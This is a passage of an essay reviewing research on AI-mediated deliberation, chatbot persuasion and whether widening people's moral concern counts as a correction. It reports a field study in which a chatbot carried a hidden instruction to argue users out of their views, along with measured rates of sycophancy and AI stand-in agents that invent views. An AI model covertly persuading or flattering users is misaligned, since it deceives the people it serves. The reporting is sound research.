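The extra weight for minorities is an average across many discussions, so it doesn't protect the minority in any particular one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method. If one statement beats every other in head-to-head votes, this method always picks it, however much the losing side dislikes it.

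Suppose five people are discussing whether their town should house asylum seekers, and they rank four statements.

| Statement | Three participants | Other two |
|---|---|---|
| A: house nobody | 1st | 4th |
| B: house a few families | 2nd | 3rd |
| C: house a hundred people | 3rd | 2nd |
| D: house everyone the government sends | 4th | 1st |

Statement A wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But two of the five people like it least, so calling it common ground would be odd.

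Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s, called the proportional veto core. A bloc of participants can rule out a statement if

share of statements that everyone in the bloc prefers to it > 1 − bloc's share of the group

The two participants are 40% of the group, so they can rule out a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They prefer B, C and D to A, and those three are 75% of the statements, so A is out. The threshold for the other three participants is only 40%, so they can rule out C and D. That leaves B, which no participant ranks first or last.

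One person in this group couldn't rule out a statement alone, because they would have to prefer more than 80% of the statements to it, and they can prefer at most three out of four, or 75%. With sixteen statements, they could rule out their bottom three.

A small group can meet the guarantee with a simple procedure. Five people, for example, start with six statements, and each in turn strikes out the one they like least among those left. The last statement left always meets the guarantee. For large populations, Chooi and colleagues draw many statements from a language model and repeatedly ask a randomly chosen person to strike one out. They prove that with enough draws the result very probably comes close to meeting the guarantee.

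In one example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method treats interchangeable statements as one, so a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win. Under the veto rule, any bloc larger than 1% of the group can stop it, so eleven people would be enough in a town of 1,000.

So far, the evidence that the rule works in practice comes from simulations in which ChatGPT supplied the statements and the preferences of imaginary voters. The rule also depends on the pool of statements. If nearly all of them are hostile to a minority, its members can strike out the worst ones and still be left with a hostile statement.

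Protecting a minority doesn't always widen concern either. If the numbers in the asylum example were reversed, with three people in favour of housing everyone and two in favour of housing nobody, the majority would choose D but the veto rule would choose C. The rule would protect the hostile participants as much as any others, but it wouldn't protect the asylum seekers, because they aren't voting.

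### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think a better voting rule wouldn't fix the underlying problem. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as something a discussion has to produce. Finding out that two sides have irreconcilable positions can be useful, but he thinks the machine's design would treat it as a failure.

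His second complaint is that nobody deliberates. Participants write twice and vote twice, always alone, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. In his view, the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation is meant for working out what those preferences should be. He adds that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". Habermas instead required that people be open to agreement and that any decision stay open to challenge.

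This matters for the moral circle because the interests that cause arguments are often the ones a group would rather leave out. Five people drafting a food policy may easily agree about price and nutrition. If one of them thinks that killing pigs is wrong, a statement that avoids the subject will probably be more popular than one that raises it. If she had been able to press the others in conversation, one of them might have come to agree with her, or at least had to explain why not. Volpe similarly warns in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* that an AI generator of consensus may cause problems for moral inclusivity.

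The developers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean consensus. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. People can also accept a statement as a fair account of the debate without sharing every view in it, and they remain free to reject any statement the machine produces.

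The 2024 results also answer part of the second complaint. Participants' preferences changed, and after two-thirds of the discussions they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But the comparison groups, who read each other's opinions without a mediator, weren't allowed to argue either, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a real conversation would have changed people's minds more, or for better reasons.

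I find the reply convincing about what such a system could do and less so about what this one was built for.

The Habermas Machine's developers trained it to maximise endorsement, so a draft that names a painful disagreement has to compete with vaguer drafts that offend nobody. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that every statement include a line naming the group's unresolved value conflicts. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people whose views few others share would get extra challenges. The paper reports no results from real groups.

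### People and animals outside the room

Habermas's own standard, as Zaghouani summarises it, is that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. By that test, five British residents can't settle asylum policy among themselves, because it also affects people who are still trying to reach Britain.

The Habermas Machine has no step that checks for such people. Suppose five residents discuss a planned chicken farm, and all of them write about jobs, smell and traffic. The drafting model could still mention the hens, but the residents would see that draft only if the second model predicted they would like it, and it would win only if they voted for it. If one resident writes about the hens, their welfare has a better chance of being included, but it counts only as that resident's opinion.

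Participants do sometimes side with people who aren't in the discussion. In 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After using the machine, 51% supported making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, up from 39%. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Support for reaching net zero emissions, which would mostly benefit people in the future, rose from 75% to 80%, though the evidence for that shift was weaker.

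The team found no significant link between how the machine's statements leaned and how people's views shifted. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so the shifts could also have come from spending an hour thinking about the questions. The shifts also may not reflect wider concern, since someone might want fewer prisoners because prisons are expensive.

The developers had also sensibly removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the experiments provide little evidence about groups that share a contempt for someone. The machine doesn't check facts, and the team acknowledges that harmful opinions could lead to a harmful statement. Five people who all despise prisoners, for example, might just get a well-written version of what they already think.

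In 2026, the developers recognised that a discussion can harm people who aren't part of it. Their main answer is to include more of the people a decision affects, using a system that can handle thousands of participants. That could work for non-citizens if organisers invite them and translate for them, but it can't work for animals or people who haven't been born yet. The assessment quotes Habermas's ideal that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded", but a discussion could meet that ideal while ignoring every animal, since animals can't contribute.

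### Bringing the other group in

When the people missing from a discussion can take part, the obvious remedy is to invite them, but hostile groups may come away more hostile than before. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues tested whether an AI facilitator could help in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (2024). In 2022, under Taliban rule, they recruited 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras, whose communities have a long history of violent conflict. Each online group had two Pashtuns and either two Tajiks or two Hazaras. Participants could see each other's ethnicity but not their names.

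The groups spent two hours writing a proposal about Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days on a plan to improve informal settlements. In three-quarters of the groups, a simple chatbot sorted comments into issues, ideas and arguments and posted prompts such as "What are the merits of this idea?" The chatbot was much more rigid than a modern language model and did not argue for any position.

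The team measured prejudice by asking how close a relationship participants would accept with a member of the other group, on a scale from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). This scale comes closer to measuring moral exclusion than a feeling thermometer does.

| | Before | After both discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, with AI facilitator | 3.04 | 2.78 |
| Prejudice, without | 2.50 | 3.00 |
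| Anxiety (1 to 5), with AI facilitator | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Anxiety (1 to 5), without | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Prejudice fell with the facilitator and seemed to rise without it, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant. But the people who got the facilitator happened to start with more prejudice, and the two sets of groups finished only 0.22 points apart, so some of the contrast may be regression to the mean. Only eight groups went without the facilitator, and the analysis of individual scores didn't account for the possibility that one bad-tempered discussion affected all four people in it.

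Sahab and colleagues also chose educated English speakers aged 23 to 37 and did not register their analysis in advance. The result is encouraging for such a difficult setting, but it needs repeating. If it holds up, the facilitator's advantage is that it didn't need prior knowledge of Hazaras' views, because Hazaras took part in the discussion and could express them directly.

### When an AI speaks for the absent

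*GroupEnvoy* takes the other approach and uses an AI model to represent a group that is absent from the discussion. Three Chinese students in Japan discussed how to reduce conflicts in an international dormitory. The researchers gave the transcript, the students' plan and their personal backgrounds to a Gemini model, which represented them in discussions among Japanese students working on the same problem. They instructed the model to flag its guesses and not to approve proposals that contradicted what the Chinese students had said.

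Nine Japanese students talked with the agent, and eight read the same material in a document. Both groups became less anxious about contact with Chinese students and warmer towards them, and no difference between the groups was significant. The paper stresses that anxiety fell further with the agent, by 1.17 points out of 7 compared with 0.34. But the students who used the agent started out more anxious, and the two groups' averages ended up almost identical, at 4.13 and 4.06. With 17 people, the study is too small to show whether the agent was better or worse than the document.

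The interviews suggest that the agent could be worse than the document in one respect, because it may bring a group's interests into the discussion while giving participants a reason to think less about them. Three of the nine students said they had left it to the agent to consider the Chinese students' perspective, and one had assumed "GroupEnvoy would handle that for me". Several of those who read the document could picture the Chinese students as individuals, while most of those who used the agent saw it as the voice of a collective.

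Two of the three Chinese students later checked the agent's 30 replies. One judged that 29 matched what the students had said or would agree with, and the other judged that 28 did. The errors included mixing up two students' life stories and inventing views nobody had expressed. The agent represented these three students well, but a different three might have complained about different things, and the Japanese students had no way of knowing that.

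AI agents that speak for people can also drift towards what the model would say anyway. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join discussions on their behalf. When agents wrote opinions from memory, the opinions within a discussion were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is identical) than when agents first interviewed their users on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

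The pattern is what one would expect if the model was filling gaps with its own defaults, although similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, and only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic. Low and colleagues let users edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the site emails them each week about the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

The safeguards in both projects rely on someone reading what the stand-in said and objecting if it is wrong, which animals and future people can't do. The models' defaults are a particular worry for farmed animals, because models tend to treat pigs much as Western custom does. An agent speaking for pigs might ask for slightly larger pens and never question the slaughter, and the group would believe it had heard the pigs' side.

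Experts could check some of what such an agent says. Researchers can measure how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest, so they can test a claim that hens want nests. Climate scientists can estimate how hot a city will be in 2100. It is much harder to check whether a hen would accept a shorter life in exchange for a better one, or how much risk people in 2100 would have wanted us to take. GroupEnvoy's rule of marking guesses as guesses would be especially useful for these harder questions, although an honest agent for hens might have to mark most of its opinions as guesses.

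Someone would also have to decide how many votes the stand-in gets. GroupEnvoy represented as many Chinese students as there were Japanese students in the discussion, which seems fair for two groups sharing a dormitory. There is no obvious number for a farm with 20,000 hens and five human neighbours. With one vote in six and sixteen statements to choose from, the hens' agent could rule out the two worst for the hens under the veto rule. With 20,000 votes, it would decide everything. The voting rule can't settle how many votes the agent should get because it takes the list of voters as given, so whoever draws up that list decides much of whose interests will count.

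## Do the experimental effects carry over to ordinary use?

Most of the effect seen in experiments seems to disappear in ordinary use when a chatbot quietly argues for something the user didn't ask about. The best evidence for this comes from a field experiment on an economic policy. Nobody has run a comparable test on moral concern. The effect may carry over better when people ask for advice.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

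In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform much like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

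The chatbot was instructed to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once, if a conversation touched on something like jobs or taxes. Otherwise, it was supposed to leave basic income out of the conversation.

In the final survey, the 632 people in one of the other two groups each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone else chatted about autumn. This let the team compare quiet and open persuasion on the same subject, with people recruited in the same way.

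| Type of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

On the five-point scale, these effects are about 0.05 and 0.49 points. The team also treated a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks shifted it by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

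### Why the effect was so small

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of the conversations in the quiet-persuasion group, and after five weeks a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The team then gave all participants an economics news story and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the quiet-persuasion group never encountered basic income in their conversations.

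This can't be the whole explanation. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, which is five times what the team found. They estimate from the actual result that people who heard such an argument because of the instruction moved by only 0.068 standard deviations.

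The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. The effect may also have faded, since the team measured it immediately after the open conversation but days or weeks after the quiet one. The quiet chatbot's effect was 0.099 among people who had talked about a relevant subject within 24 hours of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. These people chose when to talk about money, so the pattern is only suggestive.

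An earlier test on the same platform suggests that getting people to discuss a subject matters more than telling them about the persuasion. Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. By nine weeks after the instruction ended, the team could no longer detect an effect. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one concerns social media and the other basic income, but the persuasion was hidden in both.

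Participants who used the quiet persuader were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). A company whose chatbot pushed harder might change more minds but lose more users.

### Is basic income a good stand-in for moral concern?

Support for basic income is weak evidence of whose interests people count, because it depends partly on what they think the policy would do. All three survey questions were also about payments to Americans or US citizens, so someone whose support rose on all of them could still give no weight to immigrants.

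The team chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it, and they would expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. Attitudes to immigrants would probably be harder to shift, and there would be fewer chances to shift them, since immigration came up in only about 0.3% of conversations on the platform. People in the quiet-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each, so that rate would give roughly one conversation about immigration for every five people. If each of those conversations reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, as AI deep canvassing did immediately afterwards, the average reduction across all users would be about 0.02 standard deviations, even if none of it faded.

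Concern for animals might work differently because people often ask chatbots about food. A chatbot that brought up hen welfare whenever someone asked for an omelette recipe could raise the subject often, but it might also annoy people into switching to another chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The experiment also tested only persuasion that users hadn't asked for. It has little bearing on sycophancy, where users raise the subject themselves, as when a man complains to a chatbot about his neighbour. The influence of sycophancy depends partly on how often people bring moral questions to AI and what answers they get.

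### How often people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of these. Ethics was one of five categories that made up most of the rest, so conversations mainly about ethics were less than 1.5% of the total.

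That figure leaves out many relevant conversations. Anthropic put each conversation only in its most prominent category, so a question about whether to move a frail parent into a care home might count as health. It also excluded requests for opinions on general questions, so "Should I report my colleague?" would qualify, but "Do fish matter morally?" probably wouldn't.

Other counts are lower. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that 92 of 10,000 opening requests in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations released in 2024, asked for personal advice. In 23 of them, important values conflicted. This count missed any dilemma that emerged later in a conversation. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as "asking", but that category would include both moral and practical questions.

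Surveys suggest wider emotional use than chat logs do because they count people instead of conversations. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, and Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five adults under 30 do. Someone who consults a chatbot about a painful decision twice a year adds little to the logs, but those two conversations may matter more than a hundred about spreadsheets.

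When people do ask for moral judgments, they most often ask about people they know. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 7,883 of them, or about one in 190, users handed moral judgments to the model to a moderate or severe degree. They typically asked questions like "am I wrong" and "does he love me", most often about the character or behaviour of someone in their lives, and few disputed the model's verdict.

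These conversations might affect how fairly users treat a husband or sister, but they seldom seem to raise the question of whether a whole group deserves moral concern. Users discuss groups in other conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. It isn't clear how many of those involved a moral question.

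### How often models challenge users

Claude rarely resists users' values outright. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed 308,210 Claude conversations on subjective matters from February 2025. Claude supported the user's values in 43% of them, suggested another way of looking at things in 6.6% and resisted in 5.4%. In the rest, it was neutral or the user expressed no values. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people asked for harmful, explicit or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. Claude probably seldom resisted strongly when someone was only being unfair to a neighbour.

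Sycophancy is a better indicator of missing criticism than a low rate of resistance, since most people's values don't need resisting. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations that asked for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

These rates are much lower than those Cheng and colleagues found in quarrels, but Anthropic had one Claude model judge whether another was willing to disagree and speak frankly, rather than using human verdicts as the standard. A reply could pass this test without addressing how the other person in a quarrel saw it.

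Newer models may be less sycophantic. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had it continue them. In conversations about relationships, it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The company acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of it.

### Guessing what the researchers want

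As in the survey about chimpanzees, participants in the basic-income study could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted, because they answered the same three questions immediately before and after the open conversation. They were also far more likely (by 1.55 standard deviations) to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn. Part of the difference between 0.36 and 0.034 may therefore come from politeness that would be absent in everyday use.

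It is hard to say how large a part this plays. Some effects survived attempts to rule it out, such as the warning message in the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories and Walter's disguised follow-up survey on Ukraine. Most of the experiments on moral concern had no such check. The quiet group's results were not entirely free of the problem either, because participants knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information.

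### From attitudes to actions

People often act on AI advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing personal matters such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, which is high even allowing for some exaggeration.

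The results are mixed when people have to give something up to benefit someone else. People gave more to Save the Children straight after talking with Claude, but conversations that presented immigrants as fellow Americans didn't detectably increase sign-ups to organisations that help immigrants. Most of the reductions in prejudice also shrank or disappeared within weeks, which leaves them little time to affect behaviour.

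People can also act on AI's words without changing their attitudes, and a survey of attitudes would not detect this. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it, and some wrote "it wasn't me". Similarly, a resident could ask a chatbot for a letter objecting to a hostel for asylum seekers and send one much harsher than their own opinion.

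Longer studies of how people treat one another would help. An Oxford Internet Institute project uses a long-running randomised trial to examine whether prolonged use of language models changes how people perceive others.

### Mostly Americans, and often GPT-4o

Many of the experiments on prejudice, animals and quarrels recruited Americans online, and a large share used GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. Exceptions include the studies in Britain, Kenya, Hong Kong and Afghanistan. The UK AI Security Institute tested political persuasion by 19 models on more than 700 issues with over 76,000 participants, but it measured political attitudes rather than moral concern.

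The size of the effect can depend heavily on the model and the participants. Before launching their platform, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. DeepSeek V3.2 shifted their attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, both well above the 0.36 among registered voters. This may be because people who take surveys for money are easier to persuade or more eager to please. The voters weren't typical either. Fewer than one in a thousand of the nearly five million people invited enrolled, and Democrats were overrepresented.

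People who volunteer for studies of AI advice may also be unusually keen on it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of the 121 participants already asked chatbots about personal decisions at least a few times a week. Frequent users may trust chatbots more than most people do, or they may have learned to discount the flattery.

Newer models could produce different results. Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money than professional canvassers, so experiments with GPT-4o may understate how persuasive chatbots can now be when persuasion is their goal. But if models are becoming less sycophantic, the older experiments may overstate how often chatbots tell users they are in the right.

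Even current models from one company differ. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compared about 310,000 conversations in 20 languages. Opus 4.7 was more likely to challenge users' assumptions, while Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed their ideas. Claude was also warmer and more deferential in Arabic than in English, even after adjusting for what users asked about. These differences were small compared with the variation between conversations. Still, an experiment in English may overstate how often an Arabic speaker who complains about a neighbour would hear the neighbour's side.

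## Would a wider circle after an AI conversation count as a correction?

A wider circle counts as a correction only if the person was making a mistake before the conversation and the conversation fixed it. Most of the experiments measured how much people's views changed, which can't show whether a mistake was fixed. Chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods, so a change of view isn't evidence that the earlier view was wrong.

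There is still a simple argument that widening is often a correction:

1. People exclude many beings because of false beliefs, or because of inconsistencies they haven't noticed.
2. An AI aid can expose these mistakes.
3. A person who then cares about more beings has corrected an error.

This argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to decide which moral theory is true. If a woman ignores fish only because she thinks they don't feel pain, and they do, she is wrong by her own standards. But the argument works much better for her than for many other people.

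### How much exclusion is a mistake?

The first premise is partly true. Doubts about whether digital humans could suffer seem to explain part of people's low concern for them. But the preference for humans over animals that Caviola and colleagues found doesn't rest only on beliefs about animal minds, so much of it would probably remain even if people had better information.

Inconsistency is common too. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, cite research in which racist intuitions still distorted the judgments of people committed to equality. They also note that plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not.

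An AI could point out a mismatch like this, but there is always more than one way to remove it. Suppose a man believes three things:

- It is wrong to make a dog suffer for a slightly cheaper meal.
- It is fine to do the same to a pig.
- There is no morally relevant difference between dogs and pigs.

He can't keep all three. Giving up the second would widen his concern, and giving up the first would narrow it but leave him just as consistent. He could also give up the third by finding a difference, such as that dogs have lived in people's homes for thousands of years. He can't settle whether that is a good reason or a convenient one by checking for contradictions, because it is a moral question.

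The second premise depends on what the AI does. A model can expose a false belief or a contradiction if it looks for one, but ordinary models often side with the user or leave the animal out. The third premise has the most serious problem, because some people exclude a group without holding a false belief or contradicting themselves.

### Informed, consistent and still indifferent

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this man was plainly irrational. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so the man is making no mistake if his values really are coherent. Street accepts the same conclusion about more repugnant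 characters, such as a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He may have no reason of his own to stop, even though everyone else has excellent reasons to prevent him from hurting people.

It is harder to imagine people like this than it seems. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, describes her point that if the man's indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday begins, his earlier self has been plotting against the self who must now suffer. A milder split is probably common. Someone may feel terrible about pigs while talking to a chatbot at night and order bacon the next morning. That person isn't coherent, and reflection might help.

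But a coherent person can exclude a group without being anything like Caligula. A woman might care about human pain but give no weight to the pain of hens, even though she knows how they live on factory farms and accepts that they suffer. She has no pets and gives no weight to other animals' pain either. An AI could show her many films without finding a false belief or a contradiction in her views.

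Moral realists think some moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so she could be wrong about hens in the way people can be wrong about the age of the Earth. But showing that she is wrong would take a moral argument, not more facts about hens. Other philosophers think that what is valuable for a person depends on what they would value after ideal reflection. On this view, she is mistaken only if ideal reflection would change her mind.

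The answer depends on what "ideal" includes. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss an account by Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. The observer is also consistent, dispassionate and disinterested, but otherwise a normal person. "Disinterested" means not favouring any individual just for being that individual. Depending on how broadly this requirement applies, it may rule out some of the woman's preference for humans from the start. In that case her circle would widen because the philosopher put impartiality into the definition, rather than because she learned something. If ideal reflection requires only full information and consistency, her circle may stay the same.

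People can also become fully informed in more than one way. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse and then reads moral philosophy might reach different conclusions from someone who does the reverse. The visit might show them what the suffering is like, or it might overwhelm them. Letting people choose their own way of reflecting doesn't solve this, because some would choose never to look inside a farm. Asking which way they would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because it assumes we already know which way of reflecting is ideal. Their approval afterwards is weak evidence of a correction, since a successfully brainwashed person would also approve.

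A partial solution is to look for convergence. If people end up with similar views whichever model they use and whichever order they hear the arguments in, the choice of procedure matters less. Researchers could test this by randomizing both. If the results differ a lot, it may be misleading to say that reflection uncovers what a person really values, and at some point the person may simply have to decide.

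### Can a narrower circle be a correction?

The argument also treats wider concern as better concern. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects that the usual history of moral progress leaves out everything people stopped caring about. He cites a story in Herodotus in which the god Pan complains to a messenger that the city has neglected him, and the authorities listen respectfully and put it right. Gods, spirits and sacred places once made up much of the moral circle, and modern societies have dropped nearly all of them. His other examples include graves, prisoners and fetuses. He argues that people overlook such losses because they define whatever fell outside the circle as not worth counting.

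The gods are his weakest example if they never existed, because a Greek who stopped sacrificing to Apollo gave no less weight to any real being. Gwern quotes C.S. Lewis making a similar point about witches. People stopped executing them because they stopped believing in them, and Lewis thought this was an advance in knowledge but not in morals, just as a man isn't humane for putting away his mousetraps if he thinks he has no mice.

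Lewis's point applies to narrowing the circle as well as widening it. If a person corrects an error by learning that fish feel pain and then counting them, so does a person who learns that there is no spirit in the river and stops counting it. The same would be true of someone who thought their robot vacuum cleaner got tired and learned from a chatbot that it didn't.

Prisoners and the dead support Gwern's argument better, because they exist or once did. No discovery about the dead showed that their wishes don't matter, so a decline in concern for them needs another justification. The usual account of moral expansion can't provide one if it leaves such cases out. Gwern also finds it odd that people think they can predict moral progress, since anyone who knew where it was heading could adopt the better view today. He allows that most people may change slowly, so a careful observer could get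 ahead of them. Still, a developer who trained a model to favour wider concern because "history goes that way" would be relying on a trend that may be partly a result of selective counting.

*Beyond the Expanding Circle* adds that people can extend concern too far, to things without welfare or interests. It also suggests that people have given some beings less than zero weight, treating the destruction of a plague of insects or an enemy army as good in itself. A farmer who stopped wanting locusts to suffer, but still didn't care whether they did, would arguably have improved. The Moral Expansiveness Scale could not record that improvement because its lowest score is 0.

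People can rank the things they care about in troubling ways. Rottman and colleagues found that some people value nature above human outgroups. Suppose a chatbot persuaded a man to care about an ancient forest, and he came to put it ahead of the foreigners who lived beside it. His circle would contain more things, but anyone calling this a correction would have to explain what interests a forest has and why those people should come second to it.

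### An advisor that applies the user's values

Philosophers proposed AI aids to moral reflection before today's chatbots existed. Giubilini and Savulescu's version, the artificial moral advisor, starts from values the user supplies. It gathers relevant facts, works out which option best fits those values and recommends it. For example, a user who cares about animal welfare could ask which eggs to buy. Users who can't state any principles would say what they think is right in various situations, and the advisor would infer some rules from their answers. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

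Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that such a system would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Their first answer is to have a group of moral experts add filters, so that the advisor wouldn't recommend acts such as killing or stealing. But they base the filters on principles that liberal societies already enforce, such as tolerance and the protection of persons' lives. These filters would protect an unpopular minority from the worst advice, but they would do almost nothing to protect animals such as hens.

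Giubilini and Savulescu's second answer is that advice can prompt people to rethink their values. If a committed utilitarian learns that her principles require her to give away half her income, she has to reconsider either the principles or her reluctance to give that much. This could widen her concern for strangers, but it could also lead her to weaken her principles. The examples they give include settling for giving a third, or adopting a less demanding kind of utilitarianism.

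The advisor would leave weight-based exclusion in place, because the user supplies the weights. It would also miss some belief-based exclusion, because the user's values determine which facts it looks up. A user who asked it to avoid all suffering might learn that fish feel pain, but one who asked it only to be fair to workers never would.

### An assistant that questions them

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) makes two criticisms of this design. Users are too passive, because they can accept the advice without understanding how it follows from their values. The advisor also gives them little reason to question those values once they have chosen them.

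In Lara and Deckers' alternative, the user answers a moral question first, and the assistant then checks whether the facts are right, the key words are clear and the reasoning is valid. It also compares the answer with the main positions in ethics and with common opinion, warns the user if tiredness or hunger might be affecting their judgment, and offers practical help with carrying out the decision. It typically asks questions such as "What makes you think that?" and "What about this other reason?" The user always makes the final decision.

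This assistant would address more of a user's exclusions than the advisor would. If fish came up, it could challenge a belief about them whatever the user's values, and it could ask why a parrot counts and a hen doesn't. The table shows what each design would probably do for a user who gives hens no weight. These predictions are based on the designs, not on experiments.

| The user's situation | Advisor | Socratic assistant |
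|---|---|---|
| Thinks hens can't suffer, but wants to avoid causing suffering | Probably corrects the belief | Probably corrects the belief |
| Thinks hens can't suffer, and has not listed suffering as a concern | Leaves it alone | Can correct it if hens come up |
| Cares about parrots but not hens, and can't say why | Leaves it alone unless its advice surprises the user | Exposes the mismatch, which the user may resolve either way |
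| Knows hens suffer and consistently gives this no weight | Leaves it alone | Asks for reasons, but finds no error |

The assistant wouldn't be neutral either. One of Lara and Deckers' sample questions is whether the user knows that a value is uncommon. That might make a bigot think again, but also might discourage someone who cared about bees before most people did. They also want the assistant to demand consistency, which is itself a value, as they point out when arguing that computers can't make moral judgments.

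Lara and Deckers admit that better reasoning may not make anyone act better. A person can conclude that factory farming is wrong and still buy factory-farmed chicken. They hope that good arguments, and perhaps virtual reality that lets people experience the lives of distant others, will indirectly motivate people to act. They also expect people to trust a machine more than a human discussion partner. That would make the assistant more persuasive, but people who trust it more may stop checking its reasoning.

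### Would people lose the ability to judge for themselves?

People who rely on satellite navigation can become worse at finding their own way. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about "moral deskilling", a similar loss of moral skill in people who leave hard decisions to machines. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) argues that this would be worse than losing the ability to read a map, because being able to reason about right and wrong is valuable in itself. The paper also points out that users who lost access to the machine would be no better at moral decisions than before.

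One reply to the worry that AI will make people less skilled is that it depends on how they learn from it. If you tell a friend that it is raining, her knowledge depends on your being reliable, but if you point at the window, she can see for herself. Similarly, people who take moral orders from an AI depend on its reliability, while people it helps to notice reasons can see those reasons for themselves. Professional Go players have improved their own game by studying how an AI plays, so machines don't have to make people less skilled.

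People who understand a reason for widening their moral circle can apply it to new cases. Someone who avoids eating octopus because they understand that it can suffer can ask whether squid can suffer too. They would have no basis for deciding about squid if they avoided octopus only because a chatbot said so.

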